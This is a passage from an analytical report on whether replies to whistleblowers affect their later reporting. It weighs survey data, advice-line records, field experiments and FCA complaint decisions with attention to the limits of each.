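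The gap is wider for patient safety. About 71% of respondents would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, while 55% were confident that their organisation would address those concerns. The National Guardian's Office calls this the "action gap" and warns that encouraging people to speak up and then failing to respond can disillusion them. The warning matches the frustration explanation, but the survey measures confidence in employers and does not show that encouragement caused disillusionment.

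The same survey asks directly about feedback on errors and near misses in hospitals and other services:

- 86% of staff said that their organisation encourages them to report errors.
- 67% said that it takes action to stop reported errors from happening again.
- 61% said that they get feedback about changes made in response.

Patient Safety Learning, a charity, focuses on the other 39%. It argues that staff who cannot see their organisation acting on safety concerns may be less motivated to report them. The argument is reasonable, but the 39% includes people who neither agreed nor disagreed, and the question is about feedback on changes in general, not whether anyone replied to the person who made the report.

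Between 2024 and 2025, confidence that the organisation would address a concern fell by almost two percentage points to its lowest level in five years, but the share of staff who get feedback about errors fell by only 0.3 points, so something other than feedback on errors probably caused most of the drop in confidence. The comparison is rough, because raising a concern about bullying or staffing is different from logging a medication error.

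Differences between types of NHS organisation are consistent with the idea that staff feel safer speaking up when their organisation acts on reports. In community trusts, which run services such as district nursing, 76% of staff said that their organisation acts on reported errors and 70% felt safe to speak up. In ambulance trusts, the figures were 55% and 54%. But ambulance staff face more abuse from the public and different working conditions, so these averages cannot show that acting on errors makes people feel safe.

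### Reasons for going outside the company

Some surveys ask people to explain a step they have already taken, so they don't rely on intentions. Only 3% of American whistleblowers went straight to the government, according to Constantine Cannon's *Shattering the Myth of the Whistleblower as a Rogue and Disloyal Employee*, a law firm's summary of the Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012). Most tried to solve the problem inside the company first.

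The centre's next survey, in 2013, asked people who had reported outside their company why they did so. Harned (2014) lists their reasons in *Whistleblower Protection*. Respondents could give more than one. Half said the problem was continuing and they thought someone outside could stop it. Forty-five percent did not trust anyone in the company, and 40% had suffered retaliation after their first report. Thirty-six percent said the company had acted but they were dissatisfied, and 29% said it had not acted at all.

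More people therefore complained about what the company did than about its doing nothing, which doesn't fit well with the idea that silence is the main reason people leave. But employees can describe only what they could see, and some of the 29% may have worked for companies that investigated properly and never told them.

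## Records of where whistleblowers went after an unanswered report

Records of whom whistleblowers told, and in what order, are a better test than surveys of the claim that getting no answer drives whistleblowers to the press, because surveys rely on what people remember and are willing to say about their reasons. A whistleblower who gets no answer can say nothing more, take the report to another official body such as the police or a second regulator, or go to a journalist. Researchers often count the last two together as "external" reports.

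In a large set of British records, only about 1 in 150 attempts to raise a concern went to the press. Reports to other outside bodies were many times more common. The number of people who stopped raising their concerns is much harder to determine, because most of the records end before the case does.

### The advice-line files

These records come from the advice line of the charity Protect, then called Public Concern at Work. An adviser takes notes each time a worker phones, so the file records whom the worker told and what happened. *Whistleblowing: the inside story* (Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich, 2013) analysed 1,000 files from August 2009 to December 2010. In 868 of them the caller had already raised a concern, while the other 132 callers only intended to. Almost 30% of all callers worked in health or social care, and 7% in financial services.

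The researchers coded each person's first four attempts, noting whom they told, how managers treated them and what happened about the wrongdoing. Two coders separately coded the same 90 files to agree on the categories, and one of them then coded the rest. The codes depend on what callers told the advisers. A case counted as "nothing is done" if the caller said that the recipient had ignored them or denied the wrongdoing, so the category mixes silence with answers the caller disagreed with. It probably also includes some people whose employers had acted without telling them.

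Two other publications use the same files, so all three count as one piece of evidence. *Submission to the Call for Evidence on The Whistleblowing Framework* (Vandekerckhove and James, 2013) covers reports to regulators. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) traces the order in which people approached different recipients.

The callers were not typical whistleblowers because, as Vandekerckhove and Phillips point out, people whose reports had worked had little reason to phone. The files are therefore poor evidence of how often employers respond, but fairly good evidence of what people do when nobody responds.

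### Where people went next

Among callers whose files recorded a result, 74% said nothing had happened after their first attempt. The share fell to 63% after the second attempt and 44% after the third. Persistence may have helped, but people also chose different recipients on later attempts, and those with the least hope of success may have dropped out. Of those who went first to their line manager, 89% saw no action or had little faith in the investigation, compared with 47% of the 19 who went first to a regulator.

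Of the 352 finance workers who contacted Protect between 2017 and 2019, 33% said that nobody listened, as did 38% of whistleblowers in 2025, according to Protect's *Impact Report 2025* (2026). But the 2017–2019 files also show where people went next.

| Stage reached | No further attempt on file | Employer or union | Regulator | Other outside body | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After first attempt (868 people) | 385 (44%) | 369 (43%) | 54 (6%) | 52 (6%) | 2 (0.2%) |
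| After second attempt (483) | 342 (71%) | 90 (19%) | 29 (6%) | 19 (4%) | 2 (0.4%) |
| After third attempt (141) | 119 (84%) | 11 (8%) | 4 (3%) | 4 (3%) | 2 (1.4%) |

The table leaves out eight attempts with an unknown recipient.

Whistleblowers approached the press only ten times in 1,514 recorded attempts. Four of these were first attempts, so they did not follow an unanswered report. Two of the four came from executives, although only 22 executives in the sample had raised a concern.

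That leaves six approaches to the press after an earlier attempt, compared with 87 to regulators and 75 to other outside bodies. The other bodies include the police, members of parliament and campaign groups, so not all are official. People who had already tried once still went to regulators about 14 times as often as to the press.

Most people who tried again stayed inside the organisation, and a third of all second attempts went to higher management. Vandekerckhove and Phillips suggest that whistleblowers look for a more independent recipient each time, whether inside or outside the organisation. Hardly any of these callers had gone to a journalist, though journalists are about as independent of the employer as anyone can be.

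### How many fell silent

Public Concern at Work's files end with each person's last call to its advice line, and the charity learned the final outcome in only 62 cases. People usually phone an advice line to ask what to do next, so many of the 385 whistleblowers (44%) who had raised their concern only once probably did something afterwards. The charity instead treats the 44% as a sign that whistleblowers lose motivation each time they have to raise a concern.

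The timing of the calls supports this doubt. Of the callers who had raised a concern or planned to when they first phoned, 40% were at their first attempt, 41% at their second, 16% at their third and 4% at their fourth. The total attempts on file follow almost the same pattern, at 44%, 39%, 14% and 3%. The apparent loss of motivation may therefore mostly reflect when people called.

Advisers' notes in the files described how the first attempt to speak up had changed the caller's own position in 327 cases. Of these callers, 7% felt unable to speak up again, which is a more direct measure of silence. Another 10% had resigned, although people who leave a job can still report what they saw there. The 7% is probably too low for whistleblowers in general, because people who have given up have little reason to ask for advice.

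By these figures, between 3% and 44% of the 868 callers gave up after a first attempt. The lower figure counts only those recorded as silent, and the higher one counts everyone without a second attempt. This range is too wide to be much use to a regulator that wants to know how many whistleblowers it is losing.

The press figures have a similar weakness, since some callers may have contacted a newspaper after their last call. The charity also advises people on how to stay within the legal protection for whistleblowers, so anyone already determined to go to the press had less reason to phone. The true share who went public is probably higher than the share in the files, but it would have to be many times higher for going to the press to be a common response.

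### People who had told a regulator

Most of the callers had reported only to their employers, so the 118 reports to regulators are the most relevant part of the files. Vandekerckhove and James checked what these whistleblowers did next. They coded no more than four attempts per person, and four of the reports were fourth attempts, so they could record a next step for only 114.

Only 25 of the 114 reports led to another recorded attempt:

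- Eight people started a formal grievance, a procedure for complaints to the employer that often concern the employee's own treatment.
- Seven went to another outside body, such as the police or a campaign group.
- Two went to a regulator again.
- Two went to the press.
- Six went to a manager, a specialist channel inside the employer or a union.

Fewer than 2% of reports to a regulator were followed by an approach to the press, about 8% by a report to a regulator or another outside body, and 78% by no recorded step. The number of grievances suggests that some people were reacting to retaliation at work rather than to the regulator's silence, and Vandekerckhove and James interpret it the same way.

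They also found that many whistleblowers had seen a regulator do nothing, but these figures are too high. Vandekerckhove and Phillips later published the same results for only the cases with a known outcome.

| When the person told a regulator | "Nothing is done", all cases | "Nothing is done", outcome known |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 20 of 31 (65%) | 8 of 19 (42%) |
| Second attempt | 32 of 54 (59%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
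| Third attempt | 16 of 29 (55%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |

The two publications give the same numbers of investigations and of cases in which the wrongdoing stopped. They differ only by 45 cases of "nothing", which seem to be files that lacked information. Without them, the share of whistleblowers who saw a regulator do nothing falls from 60% to 33%.

Neither publication links these outcomes to people's next steps, so the two people who went to the press may have been among the 23 who definitely saw nothing happen, or the regulator may have been investigating their reports. At most, 2 of those 23 (9%) had gone to the press by their last call. This figure, based on only two people, is the closest the files come to a test of the claim about silent regulators.

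People who had told a regulator were also less likely than other callers to try again after a first or second attempt. After a second attempt, 11% of those who had told a regulator tried again, compared with 29% of all callers. They may have been satisfied, or they may still have been waiting. Regulators' cases can last for years, so someone who phoned the advice line a few months after writing to a regulator may not yet have given up on it.

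### What other records add

Studies from other countries also suggest that most whistleblowers report only inside their organisation. In the Australian public-sector project that Brown led, about 90% of those who reported wrongdoing did so only internally, 7% went outside after first reporting internally, and 3% went straight outside. These figures are independent of the British files but come from the same project as the Australian surveys in the previous section.

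Vandekerckhove and Phillips also describe a Norwegian study of public employees by Skivenes and Trygstad (2010), which comes closer to measuring feedback. It counted people who reported again because those able to act had provided no improvement, explanation or clarification. An explanation therefore counted as a response, even if the problem continued. Thirty-six percent of the whistleblowers had reported again for this reason. The study doesn't give separate results for each type of recipient, so it doesn't show how many of these people went to the press.

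In the United States, Rothschild and Miethe (1999) interviewed more than 200 whistleblowers and found that people considered outside authorities only after raising the problem internally twice. Managers' attempts to discredit or punish them were a major reason they became determined to continue. Retaliation is therefore a competing explanation to silence for why people report outside. Better feedback from a regulator would not remove that motive, so an employee who has just been demoted may go further even if every official has replied on time.

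### Why famous cases look so different

Whistleblowers in well-known cases went outside their organisation much more often. In the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, half of the first reports went outside, compared with about 9% in the British files, and at least 83% of the final reports did. These shares include reports to regulators, but in at least four of the 30 cases (13%), whistleblowers gave material to journalists or to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. At most about 1% of the British callers had approached the press.

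The difference is largely due to how whistleblowers become famous. Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. Their sample therefore represents the lists, but people usually get onto such lists because their story was in the news.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that regulators ignore 1,000 whistleblowers, and 20 of them go to the press. Newspapers print their stories, and eight of the 20 become famous. Of the other 980, two become famous, perhaps through a court case. A researcher who studies the ten famous cases will find that 80% went to the press, although only 2% of all the ignored whistleblowers did.

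Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is biased towards famous cases, but argue that it is still informative because its whistleblowers, like the British callers, moved towards outside recipients over time. Both groups did move in that direction, but their rates of outside reporting differ so much that the famous cases cannot be used to estimate how often whistleblowers go outside, let alone to the press.

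They also looked for signs that each whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on a report. Of the 30 whistleblowers, 12 had, five had not, and the evidence for the other 13 was unclear. The share who had doubts is therefore between 40%, if none of the unclear cases involved doubt, and 83%, if all of them did. This range reflects only the missing information, and sampling error would widen it.

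Every whistleblower in the sample reported anyway, so the sample can't show how many people stay silent because of such doubts. It also can't show that unanswered reports caused the doubts, since some people may have expected nothing from the start.

### Security researchers and missed deadlines

A security researcher who finds a flaw in software has a similar choice. They can tell the vendor (the company that makes the product), publish the flaw, or tell nobody. The usual practice is "coordinated disclosure", in which the researcher tells the vendor privately and normally waits for a fix before publishing.

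The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the government on internet policy, convened a working group that surveyed 414 such researchers. According to NTIA's 2016 report *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, 92% generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, 4% typically published their findings directly, and 4% typically told nobody.

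But more than a quarter of the researchers had at some point published a flaw because the vendor missed a deadline for responding, and another 20% had considered it. This is much more direct evidence than the advice-line files, because the researchers named the missing response as their reason. It also suggests that going public can be a fairly common reaction to silence in some fields.

Vendors often failed to give the feedback researchers expected. While 95% expected a vendor to tell them when it had fixed the flaw, only 58% had received such a notice. About 70% expected regular communication in return for their report, and just 15% expected payment. Of those who expected a timeline for a fix, only 18% thought the vendor should meet it regardless of the circumstances. NTIA's working group concluded that a fixed date matters less than an open explanation of how the vendor sets its priorities.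 If so, progress updates might keep some researchers from publishing a flaw even when the fix is late.

The quarter who had published would include a researcher who had reported 50 flaws and published only one after a missed deadline, so the chance that any single unanswered report leads to publication could be much lower. The group also recruited participants through social media, the press and personal contacts, and expected most of them to have dealt with disclosure before.

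Security researchers, like whistleblowers, know of a danger, depend on someone else to fix it, and often cannot see whether that person is working on it. They also take risks, and 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. But half worked independently, and they generally report flaws in other companies' products, so they are less likely than an employee to lose their job for reporting. They can often prove a flaw by demonstrating it, whereas an employee may need confidential documents to show that a bank is mis-selling loans.

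A vendor is also more like an employer than a regulator, because it is responsible for the flaw. Publication puts direct pressure on it to act, and many researchers regard publication as the proper remedy when a vendor fails to respond. An employee waiting to hear from a regulator often has no agreed deadline, so it is unclear when colleagues, courts or the regulator would accept that they had waited long enough.

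## Experiments and before-and-after studies of replying to reports

Surveys and case records cannot show whether a reply makes people more willing to report again, because agencies do not send replies at random. For example, a whistleblower with clear evidence may be more likely to hear from the agency and may also have been more determined to report from the start.

Replies can appear to increase future reporting even when they have no effect, if an agency replies more often to people who were already more likely to report again. Suppose an agency hears from 200 whistleblowers, 100 with strong cases and 100 with weak ones, and replies to 80 of those with strong cases and 20 of those with weak ones. Whether or not they get a reply, 70% of people with strong cases and 30% of people with weak cases will report again. Of the 100 people who received a reply, 62 will therefore report again, compared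 with 38 of the 100 who did not, a difference of 24 percentage points.

If the agency had tossed a coin to decide who got a reply, each group would have had about 50 strong and 50 weak cases, and about half of each group would have reported again. Random assignment also balances differences that researchers never thought to measure. A before-and-after study, which compares reporting before and after an agency starts sending replies, lacks this advantage because something else may have changed at the same time.

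Even with random assignment, people who are told that the agency has solved the problem may be responding to the solution rather than to the reply. Few of the available experiments separate the two.

### Imagined reports

In a vignette experiment, participants read about an invented situation and judge what someone would do. Researchers vary the details to see which ones change the answers.

*The influence of organizational justice on the perceived likelihood of whistle-blowing* (Seifert, 2006) tested 273 internal auditors and 244 management accountants. The experiment varied the fairness of a company's whistleblowing procedures, of managers' treatment of the whistleblower, and of the outcome. A fair outcome meant the wrongdoing stopped. Each kind of fairness raised the perceived likelihood that an employee would report fraud internally. When some elements were fair and others unfair, participants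 thought reporting was more likely if the outcome was fair.

*The influence of organizational justice on accountant whistleblowing* (Seifert, Sweeney and colleagues, 2010) describes the same three effects among 447 auditors and accountants. It probably uses data from the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

Fair procedures and respectful managers also made a difference, which suggests that whistleblowers care about more than whether the company acts. But a participant who reads about a fair procedure may expect the company to act on the next report, so the results do not rule out the learning explanation. They also do not isolate the effect of a reply, since a company can follow a fair procedure without telling the whistleblower much.

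The two professions gave similar answers overall. Management accountants thought reporting more likely than auditors did only when managers treated the whistleblower fairly. Seifert suggests that management accountants' jobs protect them less than auditors' jobs do, so they may look to managers' behaviour for reassurance that they won't face retribution. If so, considerate treatment may matter most to the people whose jobs protect them least.

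In such experiments, researchers tell participants how the company behaved, whereas a real whistleblower often has to guess. Participants also risk nothing by saying that an accountant would report. Their answers, like those in surveys of intentions, are better evidence of which factors matter than of how much they matter.

### Reports that cost money

*Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (Krügel and Uhl, 2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which students played a ten-round game in groups of three. In each round, a player could take a safe €1 or choose a riskier option that normally paid €1.50. Each risky choice had a 0.3% chance of wiping out the whole group's earnings, much as one employee's fraud can ruin a company. Players saw each other's choices and could pay 10 cents to report a risky one anonymously.

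| Consequence for a reported player | Risky choices that someone reported |
|---|---|
| 50% chance of losing the 50-cent bonus | 71 of 651 (11%) |
| Earnings for the round certain to fall to 25 cents | 19 of 44 (43%) |

Reporting cost the same in both versions and nobody could retaliate, so neither factor explains why players were much more willing to report when they knew that a report would have serious consequences. This difference is consistent with people staying silent when they expect reporting to be futile. The comparison is imperfect because the harsher version changed both the size and the certainty of the penalty, and because Krügel and Uhl ran it as an extra treatment with only 60 students, all in Jena, while the weaker version included students in Munich.

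Players learned from the instructions what a report would do, so they did not need a reply to find out. This suggests that an agency could make reporting seem less futile partly by publishing how often reports lead to action, even if it can say little about individual cases. Players would have had less reason to trust such a figure from an agency they already doubted.

A weak reporting system may also be worse than none. Players made the risky choice 56% of the time when colleagues could report it and the penalty was mild and uncertain, compared with 42% with no reporting or penalty. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

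More reporting is not always an improvement. In the laboratory experiment in *Whistleblower Protection: Theory and Experimental Evidence*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider found that legal protection led to more reports, but that claims without merit gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent effect on wrongdoers. Feedback that encouraged everyone to report again could have a similar effect, although explaining why a report fell short might help someone send a better one.

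Researchers in this field have paid little attention to replies. In *Whistleblowing*, a review of law, theory and evidence, Bigus and Momsen (2023) emphasise financial rewards and protection from retaliation. The earlier experiments that Krügel and Uhl list were about whistleblowers' personalities, financial incentives, profit sharing and whether people leave reporting to others.

### Potholes and rubbish

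Reports about public services show what people do after making a real report. In the UK, people use the website FixMyStreet to tell local councils about potholes, broken streetlights and similar problems. Anyone can mark a problem as fixed, and if a council or another user does so, the site emails the person who reported it.

Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, analysed 399,364 reports from 154,957 people between 2007 and 2013. They asked whether people whose first problem was fixed were more likely to report another. A simple comparison is misleading because users supplied about 80% of the "fixed" marks, and people who return to the site to do this are probably keener than average. The researchers therefore excluded everyone who had marked their own first problem as fixed. They counted only "fixed" marks from the first 35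 days and second reports from the rest of the year.

| Users compared | Reported again: problem marked fixed | Reported again: not marked fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, simple comparison | 24.1% | 13.6% |
| Without those who marked their own problem, adjusted | 18.2% | 11.6% |

The gap shrank from 10.5 to 6.6 percentage points, so more than a third of the original difference may have come from keener users marking their own problems. The remaining gap is still large, as a fix was associated with a 57% higher chance of a second report.

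Sjoberg and colleagues adjusted for the council, the date and whether the user had attached a photo, a sign of effort. Adding detailed problem categories barely changed the result. But they did not assign fixes at random, and they acknowledge that they cannot estimate causal effects. People who write clear, polite descriptions might get faster repairs and also be more likely to write again anyway.

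The data do not separate the effect of a repair from the effect of being told about it. When a council marks a pothole as fixed, the user gets an email and may also notice a smoother road. Some users whose potholes were not marked as fixed probably had them repaired anyway. Comparing these users with those who got the email would show the effect of the notice alone, but the website has no record of which unmarked problems were fixed. The website also sent users an automatic follow-up after 28 days if nobody had marked the problem as fixed, so they were not left in complete silence.

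Getting the first problem fixed mattered less over the longer term. Attaching a photo to the first report was a better predictor of how many reports a person later made. Even among people whose first problem was fixed, about 82% did not report another within the year, and many of them may have had nothing else to report. Likewise, an agency would be wrong to assume that it had discouraged every whistleblower who never returned.

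*Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma* (Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs, 2019) describes two field experiments on reports about waste services in Kampala, Uganda. Neither recruiting people nominated by their community nor having local leaders recognise participants significantly increased reporting, according to a summary by PoliSciData. Timely responses from the government kept people reporting for several months, but only among those who had joined earliest and been reporting longest.

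The title of the policy brief on the experiments, *Government responsiveness boosts citizen reporting*, simplifies the result, since the effect appeared only among people who had sent reports for months. An effect limited to one group is more likely to be a coincidence than one that appears in everybody, but this one is plausible because long-term reporters have had more time to wonder whether anyone reads their reports. The experiments are also better evidence for the benefits of responsive government as a whole than for the benefits of replies, since PoliSciData's summary attributes the benefit to timely action.

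### Replies with nothing else changed

The cleanest test of replying to reports comes from research on phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or install harmful software. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun worked with a large company that gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. The company sent 14,733 employees eight simulated phishing emails each over 15 months.

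The company randomly split these employees in half. One half learned the result of every report they made. The other half heard back only when they had reported a harmless email, so they got no reply when they were right. The same automated system checked everyone's reports, and staff reviewed some of its decisions, so the company's follow-up did not depend on whether an employee would get a reply.

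Employees who got confirmation that they had been right reported more emails. Lain and colleagues do not give the averages, but their test result and group sizes imply a small difference of roughly 0.17 standard deviations. Attentive employees in the other half could have worked out that silence meant their report was correct, so the difference might have been larger if they had been unable to infer this.

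The analysis also exaggerates the effect by moving some employees out of their randomly assigned group. Some employees in the half that always got replies had reported only harmless emails and so never received a confirmation. Lain and colleagues counted them with the other half. Most people who reported only harmless emails had reported just one, so moving them lowered the other half's average and raised the average of the half they left.

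Lain and colleagues probably moved only about 80 of the 4,247 people in the analysis. This estimate assumes that random assignment produced about the same number of people with at least one report in each half, as it should have, because a reply cannot affect whether someone makes a first report. Moving them probably explains some of the difference but not all of it.

The company's employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the 15 months, even though half of the participants heard nothing when their reports were correct, so silence did not cause reporting to collapse. The steady overall rate is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two halves, because some people may have stopped reporting as others started.

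*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a related experiment, found that rewards had no effect on whether employees detected or reported phishing. One employee said in a follow-up interview, "I don't think you have to reward people for doing the right thing". If whistleblowers feel the same way, they may find a reply useful as information even if they do not want praise.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026), tested a much smaller signal by randomly giving anonymous upvotes to new questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Among the 22,856 users in the experiment, an upvote raised the chance of posting another question over the next four weeks by 6.3% and the chance of answering another user's question by 12.9%. A second upvote had no additional effect.

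An upvote also made the question more visible and more likely to be answered, and Wachs and colleagues think getting an answer helped draw people into the community. The upvote therefore worked at least partly by helping to solve the user's problem. An automatic reply from a regulator would not do that, so the result does not show that a simple acknowledgement is enough.

### Whether whistleblowers would respond in the same way

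Reporting a pothole takes a few minutes and reporting an email takes less, but whistleblowers can lose much more. In Beri and Baker's 30 well-known cases, 57% to 67% of whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing harmed the career prospects of 43% to 57%. Famous cases probably exaggerate these risks, but whistleblowers still risk far more than people who report potholes.

It might seem that replies must matter less when so much else is at stake. That does not follow, as a formula from Sjoberg and colleagues helps to show:

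R = P × B − C

People report if the chance that a report will make a difference, multiplied by the benefit if it does, outweighs the time and effort of reporting. A whistleblower would also have to weigh the risk of retaliation. Feedback mainly changes how likely people think it is that a report will make a difference.

Suppose a whistleblower who hears nothing thinks a new report has a 20% chance of making a difference, and good feedback would raise this to 35%. Feedback would then change the decision only for people who need a chance between 20% and 35%, because everyone else would make the same choice without it. It will have little effect if the risk to their careers means that most whistleblowers need more than a 50% chance, but it could have a larger effect than it did on FixMyStreet if most need around 30%. The experiments cannot show which is true, because none of them measured how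 high a chance whistleblowers need.

The risk of helping an agency can also change after the first report. A whistleblower whose employer already knows who they are has taken much of that risk, so answering the agency's questions or sending another document may add little to it. Feedback could therefore do more to keep someone cooperating on an open case than to persuade them to report different wrongdoing years later.

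These studies also measure only whether people keep using the same system, or whether they intend to report inside a company. A FixMyStreet user who stops reporting disappears from the data, whether they lost interest or complained to a newspaper. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about whether replies encourage people to report again, but none about whether replies keep whistleblowers from going public.

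No published field experiment appears to have randomly varied the feedback an agency gave to whistleblowers. A related field study, *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), examined whether hotlines at almost 250 firms worked. In 20% of cases, it found at least one obstacle to making a report, such as a disconnected phone line or an email that bounced. Some whistleblowers who never get a reply may therefore have sent a report that never arrived. A routine acknowledgement would help, because whistleblowers who didn't receive one would know to try another route.

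An agency could run the missing experiment by randomly choosing, when it closes cases, which whistleblowers get its standard letter and which get one that explains what staff checked and why they did or did not act. It would ask both groups whether they would report again, and compare the answers separately for cases that did and did not lead to action. Nobody would get less information than before, and the letters would not change the investigations.

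The main difficulty would be getting enough answers. If 50% of people who got the standard letter would report again, the agency would need about 385 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. At the response rate in the FCA's 2022 survey, it would have to invite about 2,500 whistleblowers to take part. The FCA receives roughly 1,100 reports a year, about a third of them anonymous, so it would need more than three years. Getting separate results for cases with and without action would take longer. An agency as large as the SEC could collect enough answers much faster, or several smaller agencies could test the same two letters and combine their results.

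## Individual cases and what the files show

Whistleblowers see their own correspondence with an agency, but usually not what its staff did with their reports. Few outsiders see both. The UK's Complaints Commissioner can do so for reports to the FCA, because reviewing a complaint gives the Commissioner access to the FCA's confidential files. The published decisions don't name the whistleblower or the firm.

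Four decisions from April 2024 to March 2026 concern people who had reported wrongdoing to the FCA and were unhappy with its response. The Commissioner did not uphold the main complaint in any of them, but the decisions contain details that surveys miss, such as who wrote to whom, when, and what the FCA was doing at the time.

### Who ends up in a case file

A whistleblower normally reaches the Commissioner only by complaining to the FCA first and disagreeing with its answer. The Commissioner is therefore unlikely to hear from people who were content with their feedback or people who have given up on the FCA. Four complaints also cannot show how common either group is.

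Complaint files over-represent dissatisfied people who stayed in official channels, while press coverage and lists of famous cases over-represent those who left them. A researcher who counted only complaints might conclude that whistleblowers who hear nothing back almost never go to the press, and news stories alone might suggest that they usually do.

Cases are more useful for showing how something happens. One well-documented case can prove that an agency may be working on a report while the whistleblower hears nothing. Dated letters also establish the order of events, which can rule out some explanations. For example, if a whistleblower called a newspaper the day after writing to a regulator, the regulator's silence was not the reason for the call.

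### Work that the whistleblower could not see

The FCA told the whistleblower who alleged money laundering only that the information "has been properly considered". The whistleblower had asked for quarterly updates, which the FCA did not send. In October 2023 the FCA upheld a complaint about the missing updates and apologised. The whistleblower went to the Complaints Commissioner the next day, because the apology did not address what they saw as the real problem, that the people they had accused seemed to face no consequences.

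The whistleblower had originally asked for regular updates, but told the Commissioner that they were not interested in the steps of the investigation, and later wrote, "my aim is to see concrete actions taken". These statements fit the view that whistleblowers care about replies only as a sign of action. The original request may also fit that view, if they wanted updates mainly to find out whether the FCA was acting. Or they may have stopped asking because they had learned that they were not entitled to the information.

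The FCA's complaint file contained its correspondence with the whistleblower but not the supervisors' records, so the Commissioner had to request those separately. Those records showed that the FCA was not ignoring the report, contrary to the whistleblower's suspicion. The decision does not reveal whether the FCA had taken action, so the whistleblower may still have been right that it had not.

Independent confirmation did little to reassure the whistleblower, who wrote after reading the Commissioner's preliminary report that there had been no concrete action for more than two years.

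The Commissioner thought the FCA could have explained more without discussing the case. It could have described how its teams divide the work and said that much regulatory action never becomes public. These facts are the same for every whistleblower, so sharing them would have revealed nothing about any firm and would have made the silence less alarming.

The FCA had promised to give the whistleblower individual feedback once the case was over. In April 2024, more than two years after the whistleblower first contacted it, the FCA was still not ready to do so. It now tells whistleblowers more in its final letters, within the limits of confidentiality law. This helps people whose cases have closed, but it does not shorten the kind of wait this whistleblower had.

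### Evidence that the FCA never requested

In another case, an employee of a financial firm reported internally in 2018 that they suspected a client of fraud. They left, came back in 2020, and made further internal reports in 2021 after learning more. They thought the firm had done too little, so they resigned in January 2022 and reported the matter to the FCA that October.

The whistleblower sent the FCA some information in November 2022 and mentioned in several emails that they had more. According to the Complaints Commissioner, the FCA reviewed what it had received but never asked for the rest. The whistleblower also complained that nobody had interviewed them. The FCA accepted that not asking was a "missed opportunity", but thought the extra material would probably not have changed its conclusions because it already had information from other sources.

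That may be true, since a regulator can know much about a firm that a former employee does not. But the FCA reached this view without seeing the material. The Commissioner treated the decision to proceed without it as a matter of investigative judgement, found no sign that the FCA had deliberately disregarded the offer, and did not uphold the complaint.

The FCA failed at follow-up as much as at feedback. A short message asking for the documents would have given it evidence to assess and shown the whistleblower that somebody had read their emails. The message need not have revealed anything about the FCA's plans. An agency that treats contact with whistleblowers only as a risk to confidentiality may overlook these benefits.

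The whistleblower could also have sent everything without being asked. The decision does not explain why they did not, and nobody outside the case can tell how valuable the material was. People may hold documents back until they know someone wants them, especially if they could get into trouble for copying or sharing them. If so, an agency waiting for whistleblowers to volunteer evidence and a whistleblower waiting for a request could each conclude that the other is not very interested.

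The Commissioner encouraged the whistleblower to submit the remaining details more than three years after the report. The whistleblower sent information that turned out to be the email from November 2022, and asked exactly which material the FCA had reviewed. The Commissioner declined to say, so even after the review the whistleblower could not be sure what the FCA had looked at. An agency could prevent this confusion by listing the documents it has received, without revealing its assessment of them.

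### Review without disclosure

In 2023 a third whistleblower reported concerns about risk controls, conflicts of interest and market conduct at a former employer. The Complaints Commissioner confirmed in March 2026 that the FCA had considered the concerns appropriately. Neither the FCA nor the Commissioner could disclose what action, "if any", the FCA had taken, because of the law on confidential information and the FCA's own policy.

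The whistleblower learned a little. Assurance from an outsider who has read the file is stronger evidence than the FCA's own, as long as the outsider would have objected if the file had been empty.

The earlier Bayes' rule example, again with invented numbers, can show how much difference this makes. Suppose silence has reduced a whistleblower's confidence in an agency to 44%. If a reviewer would be satisfied with 95% of diligent agencies and 40% of negligent ones, a favourable review raises that confidence to about 65%. If the reviewer would instead be satisfied with 90% of the negligent ones, confidence rises only to about 45%. A whistleblower who learns that the Commissioner rejected all four of these complaints might suspect that the Commissioner would be satisfied with most negligent agencies, although four cases are far too few to show it.

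The FCA had also excluded some of this whistleblower's concerns from the complaints scheme on the grounds that the whistleblower was not "affected" by the matters raised. The Commissioner did not need to decide whether that was correct. But whistleblowers often report harm to customers or markets rather than to themselves, so rules written for people with a personal grievance may leave them with no right to an answer.

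### A quick answer that did not settle the matter

The FCA replied much faster in a case from 2025. The whistleblower's employer had put them on a performance improvement plan and later dismissed them, and they had brought an employment tribunal claim. On 30 June the whistleblower asked the FCA to consider whether the firm had broken its rules. The FCA acknowledged the email the next day and said it could not intervene in employment disputes. The whistleblower sent more information, and on 9 July the FCA said its view had not changed and the tribunal was the best place for the case.

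Two days later the whistleblower complained about the FCA, and in August they went to the Complaints Commissioner. Under the learning and fairness explanations, a reasoned refusal should increase trust. The whistleblower had received something close to one, but it did not increase their trust enough to prevent the complaints.

The FCA's reasons may have been part of the problem, because an explanation that doesn't address a whistleblower's concern may convince them that nobody listened. The whistleblower agreed that the FCA could not settle their dispute with the firm. But they argued that bullying, harassment and discrimination might also break the FCA's rules, and the FCA had announced that same June that it would treat such behaviour as a potential breach. The FCA's reply was about employment disputes, so the whistleblower thought it had not engaged with the regulatory side of the report.

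The Commissioner still considered the FCA's conclusion reasonable, because the concerns were mainly about the whistleblower's own situation. A different letter might not have satisfied someone with an ongoing claim against the firm, who could have used a regulator's support.

One advantage of the fast refusal was that this whistleblower could challenge it after 11 days. The one who alleged money laundering still had no decision after about a year and a half. Both stayed in official channels.

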